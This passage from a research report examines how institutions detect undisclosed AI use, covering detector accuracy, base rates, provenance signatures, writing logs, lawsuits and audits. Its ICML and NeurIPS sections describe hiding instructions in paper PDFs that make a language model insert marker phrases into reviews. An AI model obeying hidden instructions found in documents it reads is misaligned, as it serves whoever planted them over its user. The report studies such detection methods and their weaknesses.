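These findings of zero false positives are weaker evidence than they seem. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found none in 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human texts would still have a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that size. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because a newer version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period used to measure errors.

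Saha and colleagues warn that developers may have trained the detectors on the public peer reviews used in the test. Admissions essays are private, so the figures from Isley and colleagues are probably the most realistic, although they count an applicant as wrongly flagged if the detector flagged at least one of five essays. They also count only essays that the detector labelled as AI-written. When Isley and colleagues included essays that Pangram labelled "mixed", it wrongly flagged 6% to 12% of applicants, depending on the year.

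Other detectors do worse, and their results can change from one test to the next. Jabarian and Imas tested Originality.ai, another commercial product, at a standard threshold. It missed between 3% and 37% of AI text, depending on which model wrote it, but flagged almost no human text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Originality.ai tended to flag too much human text. In Saha and colleagues' tests, the best free detector caught every basic AI review by two older models but only 72% of those by a newer group of models.

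Detectors are also less accurate on short texts. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI text and Pangram up to 7%, and each wrongly flagged about 3% of the human reviews. Many answers on job application forms are not much longer.

### Polished text and disguised text

The two studies that tested polished text got very different results for the same detector, 3% and 64%. Saha and colleagues told the model to keep the reviewer's structure and meaning, discarded results that had become too long, and counted only reviews that Pangram labelled as fully AI. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose, and counted any score above one half. Both kinds of editing are common, and many authors would call either one "polishing".

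Two reviewers who followed the same rule in the same way could also face very different risks of being flagged, depending on which chatbot they used. Pangram labelled as AI-written 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen, an open model. Saha and colleagues also found that models sometimes add new points when a reviewer asks only for better grammar, particularly if the reviewer also uploads the paper.

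They conclude that conferences can't enforce a rule that permits AI polishing but forbids AI-written content. A complete ban avoids having to decide how much AI is too much. But Pangram labelled about three-quarters of the polished reviews as human, so most people who broke the ban only by polishing with AI would go undetected.

Editing AI text makes it harder to detect, and some companies sell software to do this. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught most text that one such tool had rewritten, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr and colleagues used a different tool, and both detectors then flagged fewer than 4% of the AI texts. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 45% of disguised reviews as AI and another 48% as mixed. These studies used different software versions, rewriting tools and kinds of text, so none gives a lasting detection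 rate for disguised AI text.

Software used to disguise AI writing can also make detectors more likely to flag permitted work. When Saha and colleagues ran permitted, lightly polished reviews through rewriting software, the share that GPTZero labelled as AI rose from 3% to 66%. Some authors ask Staiman's editing company to "de-AI" their manuscripts to avoid false suspicion, and software of this kind could increase that suspicion.

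### Writers in a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The cause seemed to be that people with a smaller vocabulary choose more common words, which makes their writing more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

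This no longer describes the leading detectors. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test. Turnitin reported that the detector it sells to universities had a higher rate for non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words, though the company was assessing its own product. The 2023 explanation, that non-native writers' prose is more predictable, may not apply in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than essays by native speakers.

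Free detectors can still wrongly flag human work as AI-written. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them, with their standard settings, on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. Four that measure how predictable the words are flagged nearly every manuscript, while one called Binoculars flagged almost none. The study shows that some of these tools are useless on academic prose, but it had no native speakers for comparison, so it can't show whether they are biased against non-native speakers.

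Professional editors then corrected the same manuscripts by hand, which raised one detector's false positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The writers and their arguments were the same, so these detectors were partly responding to the style of the English.

Second-language writers may now face more risk from the AI help they use than from their own prose. They have more reason than others to have a model translate or polish their work, and detectors are least accurate on polished text.

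### How much does a flag prove?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false accusations if few submissions are AI-made. Suppose an institution checks 10,000 submissions with a detector that catches 90% of AI-made work. If 30% of the submissions are AI-made, it correctly flags 2,700 of those 3,000. With a 1% false positive rate, it also wrongly flags 70 of the other 7,000. If only 5% are AI-made and the false positive rate is 5%, it correctly flags 450 submissions and wrongly flags 475.

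| Authors who used AI | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 2,700 | 70 | 2.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 2,700 | 350 | 11% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |

A detector is equally likely to wrongly flag an honest author however many others use AI. But where AI text is rare, a larger share of the flagged works are by honest authors, so a flag is weaker evidence of AI use than it is where AI text is common.

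A student who writes 40 essays without AI, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, has a 33% chance of at least one wrong flag if the errors are independent. They may not be, because something in a student's style could trigger the detector repeatedly. In that case, most students would never be wrongly flagged, and a few would be flagged many times.

Jabarian and Imas suggest institutions decide the highest false positive rate they will accept, then adjust the detector's threshold to meet it. In their tests, Pangram caught nearly as much AI text with a limit of 0.5% as with a looser one. But the limit holds only for text like the sample the institution used to set the threshold. If that sample contained no polished work, the real false positive rate could be much higher.

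The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Before they rejected 178 papers, they had to choose settings for the AI detector Pangram. On its standard settings, 28% of submissions scored 100% AI. The organisers switched to windows of about 100 words, which make it less likely that a single AI sentence will count against a whole page, and the share fell to about 2%.

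They then rejected 77 papers outright because they scored at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and raised other suspicions, such as one person submitting several solo-authored papers. They also rejected 22 that scored at least 50% and whose authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

About 300 other papers scored at least 50%, and the organisers took no action against them, apparently because their authors had declared some AI use. However, declaring AI use did not protect papers that scored above 80%.

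The organisers had tested permitted kinds of editing on ten short excerpts, and Pangram flagged none. At the 3% error rate that Saha and colleagues found, all ten would pass about three times in four, so this test was weak. Better evidence is that none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022 scored 50% or more. Saha and colleagues also note that their rate applies to a single window. A polished paper is unlikely to have most of its windows flagged by mistake, unless something in its author's style causes errors in many of them.

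### Measuring a field without accusing anyone

A detector that is too unreliable to accuse one author can still show how common AI use is in a large group, because researchers can correct for its errors. The share that used AI is:

(flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the last row of the table, the detector flags 925 of 10,000 submissions, or 9.25%. Subtracting 5 from 9.25 and dividing by 85 gives 5%, which is the correct share of AI-made submissions. The calculation works even though more than half of the flags are wrong, and it doesn't require knowing which ones.

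*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that a free detector wrongly flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 control pages, or 8%, as AI-generated. That error rate is far too high for accusing individual people, but researchers who know it can subtract it when estimating how much of the web is AI-generated.

Estimates like these depend on the error rates assumed for the detector. The same free detector caught 36% of AI text in languages other than English, while Pangram caught 71%. Researchers who assumed that the free detector caught 90% would estimate only about two-fifths of the actual amount of AI text in those languages.

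The choice of detector also matters. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human-written and 10 of the other 500 as AI-written. Using GPTZero instead of Pangram would have lowered the number of articles labelled as AI-written by about a fifth and changed 118 verdicts.

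An estimate of how much text AI wrote can also miss what a person contributed to the content. The company behind Pangram announced that AI had fully generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 meeting. But when Saha and colleagues had models expand a human reviewer's main points into full reviews, Pangram labelled over 90% of them as AI rather than mixed. So some of the 21% may have contained a person's judgments in a model's words.

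Comparisons over time can help separate AI use from writing style. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts, but none from 2013–15 in either field. Karr and colleagues treat the recent gap as a sign that detectors behave unevenly. But the older abstracts show no such gap, so theologians' style alone can't explain it, and more AI use in theology seems likelier.

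Isley and colleagues give one of the clearest estimates of how many people break a ban. From 2023 onward, all applicants to the master's programme they studied had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 46%. The admissions office had not run a detector on the essays and accused nobody.

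Yet in the previous two years, each AI-written essay had lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with similar applicants. Readers seem to have acted on their own suspicions, which applicants had no opportunity to answer.

### How ICML caught reviewers

The machine-learning conference ICML banned language models for some of its 2026 reviewers but chose not to rely on a detector to enforce the ban. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said that either policy was acceptable. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper. A person reading the page would not see them, but they told any model given the file to include two particular phrases in its review.

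The organisers drew the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. This makes false positives rarer than any detector can, because the error rate depends on the draw and not on how the reviewer writes. A reviewer who happened to use ten phrases from the list would have about a 1 in 300 million chance of including both of the paper's phrases. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. People also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it.

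The method detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers deleted these reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, and deleted the rest of their reviews.

Authors who were reviewing in return for submitting their own papers received the heaviest penalty. ICML had warned in its *LLM Policy* that a violation could lead to the rejection of a reviewer's own submissions, and it rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers first announced that all 506 reviewers were authors of the rejected papers, but later corrected this.

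The punishment was severe, and it also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. If a paper is worth 20 times as much to a reviewer as the time a model saves, breaking the ban is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below about 5%. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the answer was likely to be caught, since in the organisers' experiments most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time. But the method was public for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer who knew about it had almost no chance of being caught.

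The marks therefore caught mainly careless reviewers and probably missed many violations. Even if the ban had covered only a quarter of ICML's reviews, the 795 would be about 4% of those. A detector had classed nearly half of the reviews under the ban as something other than human-written, though many of these may have been lightly edited.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which introduced the method, had reported better results in experiments. The most effective mark, a randomly generated fake citation, appeared in 98.6% of AI reviews on average, and over 94% of marked reviews still had their marks after a second model paraphrased them.

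NeurIPS hid instructions in papers under review in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews, and some reviewers objected. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer saw some of the hidden text when he converted papers into Word files. He recommended rejecting the first paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions to manipulate reviewers, and withdrew the accusation only after finding similar text in a second paper. When reviewers asked about the text, the organisers told them not to penalise the authors, but a reviewer who did not ask could have caused a paper to be rejected for something its authors had not done.

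Auer also argues that such traps treat reviewers as suspects and damage trust. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, says that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI. Both may be right, since the reviewers who resent the trap are often also authors who receive careless reviews.

### Labelling music without asking the uploader

The music streaming service Deezer uses software to detect AI-generated music instead of relying on uploaders, who may have an incentive to conceal AI use. The software has checked new tracks since early 2025, and Deezer labels those it finds to be fully AI-generated and keeps them out of its recommendations. In June 2026, Deezer (2026) reported nearly 75,000 such tracks a day, more than 44% of all new music it received. By October, it reported nearly 90,000 a day.

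In a survey described in *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 97% of participants failed to tell which songs were AI-generated in a blind test with two AI songs and one human song.

In Wu and colleagues' model of creators on a platform, the platform could sometimes earn more by no longer requiring creators to disclose AI use and labelling only what its detector finds. Deezer has a similar policy. Uploaders who are not asked whether they used AI gain nothing by lying about it, and honest musicians who used AI do not lose out to dishonest ones, provided that the software catches both.

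Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's detection tool could detect only songs from certain generators, and Deezer's researchers acknowledged that people could get around it. Since January 2026 the company has licensed the tool to other platforms, distributors and rights organisations. Wider use would make it harder to avoid the label by uploading elsewhere, but it would also spread any mistakes to every service that used the tool.

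### A detector can't show whose idea it was

Deezer's software analyses sound, so it would have no AI-generated sound to find in a songwriter's studio recording of a melody and lyrics taken from a model. Every check on a finished work has the same limit, because a detector measures wording, sound or pixels, while legal and other institutional rules often depend on something else.

Patents show most clearly that a finished work may not reveal whether AI made it. If a model proposes a drug molecule and a company's chemists write the patent application themselves, a text detector would flag nothing, even though a person may not have conceived the invention. If a chemist conceived the molecule and had a model draft the application, the detector might flag every page, though the patent office would not object. The molecule's structure doesn't reveal who conceived it either, because it would be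 the same in both cases.

AI-text detectors are more relevant in copyright, because the words of a novel are part of what the law protects. If a detector correctly flags a chapter as AI-written, the author should probably have declared that chapter. But a detector can flag a chapter that a person wrote and a model polished, where most of the expression is still human. It would also miss a model's detailed plot and characters if the author had written every sentence of the novel.

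Pictures raise the same problem. The US Copyright Office registered the visible parts of the artist's drawing in *Rose Enigma*, but refused to register Allen's prize-winning *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* because he would not exclude the Midjourney image from his claim. An accurate image detector should flag both pictures, since AI generated both. The cases differed because one artist had supplied a drawing, which nobody can identify from the finished picture alone.

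Karr and colleagues found the same limit in their abstracts. Pangram usually flagged an abstract whether a model had only rewritten it or had composed it from the full article. They stress that these scores reflect traces of a model in the wording, "not ownership of the ideas". They would use a detector, if at all, only as one part of a review that also considers drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's own explanation of the work.

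## Can the way a work was made be checked?

Drafts and an author's answers to questions can show things that a finished text cannot. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. A detector gets one fixed piece of evidence, while someone who can collect drafts or ask questions can choose what evidence to gather. For example, readers know only from Schnell's record that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed early structures for the paper and wrote parts of the early drafts, and that Schnell then rewrote most sections.

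People checking how a work was made often rely on the maker's word. The maker usually holds the evidence and may have a reason to show only some of it.

### Drafts, notebooks and prompt histories

A process record is evidence kept while making a work, such as drafts, laboratory notebooks or prompts. It is more reliable than a statement written at the end. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* describes how honest authors come to understate AI's role. They remember the late drafts they laboured over better than their early conversations with a model. They also compare themselves with someone who accepted everything the model wrote, rather than with someone who worked unaided. A dated prompt history corrects for both biases.

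The same paper proposes that ethicists archive records of this kind, and comes with one. Models drafted that record under the author's direction, which saves time but weakens the record as independent evidence.

Records of how a work was made have helped most when applicants wanted to prove a human contribution. Keirsey got his picture registered after he sent the US Copyright Office a time-lapse recording, and the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claimant who had kept no records.

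Applicants who choose their own records can leave things out. Sterne Kessler advises companies to have scientists write a short report before they use AI, setting out the problem, the design limits and the result they expect. The scientists then write a second report on the work and record on a form which AI results they rejected and why. But the firm advises against keeping every prompt, because an opponent could use a detailed log against the inventor. It suggests keeping some data, such as the number of results and how a person chose among them.

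It also suggests that companies refuse patent requests from scientists who have not completed a minimum number of rounds with the AI, perhaps five or ten. A scientist could meet that minimum by repeatedly typing "try again". Cooley similarly recommends recording why scientists accepted or rejected AI outputs, and advises companies not to say in a patent that the AI "designed" or "conceived" anything.

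The advice is reasonable for a company that may have to defend a patent, but the resulting file mostly favours the company. To find out what happened, a court or journal needs records that the applicant did not select.

### Software that records the writing

Writing software can record how a work was made, so the writer doesn't have to. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a teacher or conference organiser sets the rules for a task, including whether writers may use AI. Writers work in the platform's editor, which logs their typing, their pasting, their questions to the built-in AI, and the times they leave the page. When they finish, the platform issues a certificate with a replay of the session. A digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, lets readers check that nobody has altered the certificate's main contents.

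In one manual check, Zhu and colleagues had GPTZero's writing assistant generate text in Google Docs, and GPTZero's own detector still rated it as human-written. A session log would have shown where the text came from.

A writer could get round the log by having an AI agent operate the editor. Zhu and colleagues built a detector for this, based on typing rhythm and editing behaviour. It flagged 17 of 20 sessions by an agent and none of 17 sessions by people. That is encouraging, but 17 human sessions are too few to rule out that it would wrongly flag as many as 16% of them in wider use.

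Reading a model's answer off a phone and typing it by hand is easier still. Zhu and colleagues accept that their certificate can't rule this out. The log shows that a writer left the page but not where they went, and it shows nothing if they never left.

Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, tries to detect copying from how a person types. People composing a text tend to slow down where the content is more complex, while people copying one keep a steadier pace. In data from 4,971 writers, the method would correctly tell a randomly chosen composed text from a randomly chosen copied one about 83% of the time. That is far too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone, and a copyist could learn to slow down at the complex parts.

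Signing each draft does not solve the problem either. *Witnessd* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that the signer holds the key. Someone could generate a text with a model, invent earlier versions afterwards and sign them all.

Recording also reduces writers' privacy. In surveys of 30 certificate readers and 30 writers, readers rated the certificates 4.36 out of 5 on questions about fairness and trust. Writers averaged 3.73 on a different set of questions, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording. Zhu and colleagues warn that recording could turn into routine surveillance, and want writers to know what the software logs, who can see it and for how long. But for a writer whose polished or second-language prose attracts suspicion, a replay may be the best defence.

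### An inventor's word is not enough

Patent courts have dealt with self-serving evidence for much longer. When inventors have to prove that they conceived an invention by a certain date, US courts require other evidence to corroborate their testimony, because an inventor has a lot to gain from an earlier date.

The law firm Finnegan describes how strictly the Federal Circuit applied this rule in *Apator v. Kamstrup*. Apator needed to show that its inventor had the idea before a rival named Nielsen filed for a patent. It offered the inventor's declaration, emails he sent before then, and several drawings. The emails mentioned attachments but did not name them, and only the declaration identified the drawings as those attachments. The court rejected the evidence because it all depended on the inventor himself.

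Courts don't require any particular document, however. They apply a "rule of reason", weighing all the evidence together. Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Standards for AIA Derivation Proceedings* covers a dispute over whether Selner had taken an invention from someone else. The court let the patent office rely on emails from Selner's AOL account, which his attorney's law clerk had authenticated. The court said that documents made during the inventive process are the most reliable support for an inventor's testimony.

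An AI company's copy of a conversation should do well by this standard, since the company dates each message and the inventor can't rewrite it. It could show whether a chemist or the model was the first to give a molecule's structure.

The rule helps less when a challenger claims that an AI conceived a patented invention, because the challenger bears the burden of proof. In such a case, an inventor with no records may be safer than one with a complete log.

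### Getting chat logs in a lawsuit

A challenger therefore needs to obtain the logs. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs*, US courts treat prompts and outputs like any other electronic record. The other side can generally get them if they are relevant and not legally privileged.

Baker Donelson's *Privilege, Discovery, and Litigation Risks in Enforcing AI-Drafted Patents* lists what a patent challenger might request, including the prompts people used to draft the patent, search for earlier inventions and answer the examiner. Lawyers often won't be able to withhold these prompts as work product, because that protection covers material people prepare in expectation of a lawsuit, and people write these prompts to get a patent.

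Two rulings from February 2026 suggest when courts may protect conversations with an AI from disclosure. Wilson Elser's *Divergent Two Federal Courts Chart Seemingly Opposite Paths on Work Product Protection* reports that a judge in New York refused to protect a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude, which took place before his lawyers were involved. A judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT conversations that a woman representing herself had used to prepare her case. A chemist who asks a model for candidate molecules isn't preparing for a lawsuit, so the chemist's logs probably have even less protection than the defendant's.

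Chat logs can be decisive evidence of what someone was thinking. Baker Botts' *A Video Game Lawsuit Shows How Discovery Into AI Chat Logs Is…* (2026) describes a case against the games company Krafton. Its chief executive had asked a chatbot how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the former owners of a studio. Krafton then dismissed the studio's leaders and said it was protecting the game. The judge relied heavily on the chat logs in finding that this reason was a pretext. A log in which a scientist asks for a molecule and a model names the one in the patent would be just as hard to explain away.

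In a lawsuit, a court can also order fuller disclosure. Kilpatrick Townsend reports a New York case in which a lawyer disclosed part of a ChatGPT transcript and the court ordered production of the whole conversation. An applicant who shows a judge only the helpful prompts risks the same order.

These powers can affect people outside the dispute. Law360 reports that in the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve every ChatGPT conversation, including ones that users thought they had deleted. OpenAI then had to hand over about 20 million logs with identifying details removed. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?*, the judge thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people on a wiretapped phone call, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

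A log may no longer exist by the time anyone asks for it. The duty to preserve evidence begins when someone reasonably expects a lawsuit. If a drug company routinely deletes its prompts after 90 days and someone challenges its patent ten years later, the company has probably broken no rule. Logs may also be lost despite an order to keep them. A lawyer at *The New York Times* ordered staff to keep the logs of an internal AI tool, but an employee wrongly believed that the system already stored them for a year, and the system deleted them after 90 days. The *Times* avoided a penalty because the court found the logs irrelevant.

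Some pressure is building to keep more records of how AI was used. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she read. A judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, so her side had to disclose them, but nobody had kept a complete record. On December 3, 2026, the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its people and its AI each did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that this creates no new duty to keep records. But prosecutors may ask companies to justify arrangements under which an AI provider stores no prompts.

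### Signed provenance data

Some cameras and AI image generators attach a signed record to each file they make. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the record lists a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The camera or software signs the record and ties it to the file's contents. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to do this.

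A valid signature shows readers that nobody has altered the protected statements since the signing, but not whether those statements are complete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded or show that a scene is real. For example, a photographer could point a signing camera at an AI picture on a screen and get a genuine record of a photograph.

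Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that even the protected statements are less secure than the C2PA says they are. They replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the checking tools did not report a problem. In another case, a man used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid.

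Signatures can also expire. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though the file had not changed. That is a serious weakness for copyright, which lasts for decades.

Most files either never get a signed record or lose it. Users choose whether to attach one, taking a screenshot removes it, and many websites strip it from uploaded files. *C2PA content credentials*, a monitoring page from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports signed records in only 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) collected in mid-2026. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's own website, and only 13 passed validation.

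Labelling on social media depends partly on these records. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) found that only one of eight platforms told users that a marked video was not real. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a larger audit from March 2026, which posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

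Some of the losses happen because companies use different markers. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta marks them in another standard field.

A missing record is therefore almost no evidence of how a work was made. Suppose half of a set of pictures are AI-made, and 99.8% of the human pictures and 90% of the AI pictures have no signed record. A picture without a record then has a 47% chance of being AI-made, slightly below the initial 50%, because AI companies are among the most active signers.

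*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people will keep removing the records unless readers treat a missing one as suspicious. Such suspicion is reasonable only when nearly all honest work carries a record, which is a long way off. Watermarks may help in the meantime. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests using a watermark as a pointer to a stored copy of the record, so that people can recover the record if a picture loses it.

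### Supervised tests and oral questions

In a supervised assessment, an examiner watches people take a test, in person or live, to control which tools they use. The examiner then doesn't have to work out how anyone made an earlier piece of work.

Schnell shows why questions can reveal more than a finished text. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a person or a model. The best possible detector is then wrong with probability

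½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently people and models write. It runs from 0, when their texts are indistinguishable, to 1, when no text could come from both. If TV is 0.6, no detector can be wrong less than 20% of the time. An examiner can choose questions that people and models answer more differently. If that raises TV to 0.9, the lowest possible error falls to 5%.

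The examiner can also follow up on a surprising answer. Schnell suggests asking why the author chose an example or where a quotation came from, or changing an assumption to see whether the argument still holds.

Oral questions test whether people understand a work, not whether they made it. A student who had a model write an essay and then studied it carefully might answer them all. Such questions are enough for a journal if, as Mirończuk argues, authors must be able to justify and defend their claims. They don't help a patent examiner, because a chemist can explain a molecule well even if a model proposed it.

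Schnell argues from probability and reports no trials of oral or supervised tests. He notes that time pressure, verbal fluency and familiarity with the format affect how people perform. Nervous people and those speaking a second language would probably do worse than others who know as much. Examiners could give them more time or let them answer in writing under supervision. Tests held by video call would again leave room for hidden AI use, which employers already report in live interviews.

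Supervised and unsupervised scores are hard to compare because honest people who score very high on one test tend to score lower on the next. Suppose an employer's applicants average 60 both on a test at home and on a similar test in the office, with the same spread of scores, and honest applicants' two scores have a correlation of 0.7. Honest applicants who scored 85 at home would then average only 77.5 in the office, because very high scores are partly luck. Nerves could lower their scores further. A fall of eight points is therefore no sign of cheating, and a fall to 60 is suspicious but not conclusive.

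Employers can avoid this problem by ignoring the home score once they have a supervised one. They then don't need to accuse anybody, and someone who had secret help gains only a place in the supervised round.

An employer could find out how much secret help inflates scores by randomly assigning applicants to take the same test at home or in the office. The gap between the two averages would also include the effect of nerves. Letting a third group use AI openly in the office would show how much a model adds. To know which score to trust, the employer would still have to see how the people it hired did in the job.

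### Random audits and checks in a dispute

Spending an hour on questions about each of the 19,525 ICLR submissions that Mohapatra and Pruthi studied would take one person more than nine years of full-time work. A conference could instead ask about a small random sample, using the break-even formula to set its size.

In the earlier example, a work is worth 100, the author loses 10 by disclosing AI use, the punishment for concealment is 400, and the break-even detection rate is 2%. If audits, in which authors hand over drafts and answer questions, expose half of the audited authors who concealed AI use, the conference needs to audit only 4% of papers. That means 781 interviews, or about 20 weeks' work for one person.

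In the earlier case where disclosure forfeits everything and the punishment is 100, the break-even rate is 50%, so the conference would have to audit every paper. If the punishment were 1,900, it would have to audit only 10% of papers.

Heavy punishments look unfair to honest people who fail an audit by mistake. On average, however, they need not cost honest people more. Suppose the conference audits a share a of papers, exposes a share s of the concealers it audits, and wrongly condemns a share e of the honest authors. To deter concealment it must set

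a × s × (G + F) = (1 − d)G.

An honest author's average loss is a × e × (G + F), which works out to (e/s) × (1 − d)G. The punishment F drops out because a conference that punishes more severely can audit fewer people. If e is 1% and s is 50%, the average loss is 0.2 in the first example. But with heavy punishments, a few people bear all of that loss, and someone wrongly condemned would lose 500. Committees may also hesitate to impose such a penalty without near-certain proof, which would lower s and require the conference to audit more papers.

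Auditing papers at random, rather than only those a detector flags, also makes it possible to estimate how common concealment is. If 5% of the 781 audits found concealment and audits caught half of it, about 10% of authors concealed their AI use, give or take three points.

Courts check patents and copyrights only when someone challenges them. This costs the public little and focuses checks on the most commercially important works, but it leaves undisputed works unchecked. The chance of discovery also depends on what records survive. In the earlier drug example, hiding the AI's role paid unless the chance of losing the patent over it was above 25%. If the chance of a challenge is 40%, and a challenger who gets full prompt logs wins 70% of the time, the risk is 28%, so hiding doesn't pay. If the company has deleted its logs and the challenger wins only 20% of the time, the risk falls to 8%.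 A company that wants to hide its use of AI therefore has a strong reason to delete its logs.

Employers can't rely on disputes at all, because rejected applicants rarely learn how the winner did the test.

### Which checks suit which field

In the table, "tested" means that researchers have measured the method on that kind of work, or that a court or office has used it to decide a case. "Plausible" means that the method is relevant to what the rule requires but its value in that field is unproven. "Unsuitable" means that the method measures something else or is impractical to use.

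| Method | Patents | Copyright | Publishing | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector | Unsuitable: can't show who conceived the idea | Plausible: can point to undeclared text or images | Tested: accurate on fully AI-written text, weak on polished text | Tested on CVs, but less accurate on short answers |
| Drafts, notebooks and prompt histories | Tested: courts accept records that don't depend on the inventor alone | Tested: Keirsey's recording won a registration | Plausible: shows an author's process if the record is complete | Plausible: for a portfolio of past work |
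| Recorded writing sessions | Unsuitable: typing isn't conceiving | Plausible: for text, though copying by hand defeats it | Plausible: especially for peer reviews | Plausible: for written tests, with the same weakness |
| Signed provenance data | Unsuitable: describes a file, not an idea | Plausible: for photographs with an intact record | Plausible: for images in papers | Unsuitable: applicants mostly submit text |
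| Supervised or oral assessment | Unsuitable: people can explain ideas they didn't have | Unsuitable: people can explain works they didn't make | Plausible: tests whether authors can defend their claims | Plausible: measures the ability the employer wants |
| Random audits | Plausible: the office could ask for records | Plausible: the office could ask for records | Plausible: a small share may be enough | Plausible: though retesting every finalist is simpler |
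| Checks in a dispute | Tested: a lawsuit exposed Fortress's missing human inventors | Tested: a court struck out a registration that included another person's work | Plausible: journals can ask for drafts but can't compel them | Unsuitable: rival applicants rarely find out |

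## Would different rules work better than stricter checks?

Stricter checks raise the chance of catching people who hide their AI use. An institution can also change its rule so that people lose less by telling the truth, which means raising d in the break-even formula. Changing the rule has a practical advantage, because whoever runs the checks may not want them to succeed. Wu and colleagues found that a platform can earn the most by setting a penalty too weak to end concealment.

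Some reforms still ask people whether they used AI but make them lose less by answering honestly. Others make AI use irrelevant, which removes the reason to lie about it but also means that nobody learns whether AI was used. How much that missing information matters depends on the rule's purpose.

### Patents without an inventor

Some patent lawyers want Congress to let whoever owns an invention apply for a patent without naming an inventor. Congress would replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the Patent Act's definition of an inventor and abolish the inventor's oath. A company could then patent a molecule that a model generated, such as DN1, without claiming that a person had thought of it. Competitors could no longer attack the patent for naming the wrong inventor, and the public would still get a description of the molecule.

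Owner filing would remove a reason to lie, but on its own it probably wouldn't make companies more open about using AI. They wouldn't have to say where an idea came from, and those that did would still help competitors argue that the invention was obvious. Only 4 of the 135 patents in Rai's sample mentioned AI.

Ownership would also be unclear. A company usually owns an employee's invention because the employee, as the inventor, signs it over. If a model had the idea, the person who wrote the prompt, that person's employer and the company that trained the model might all claim it.

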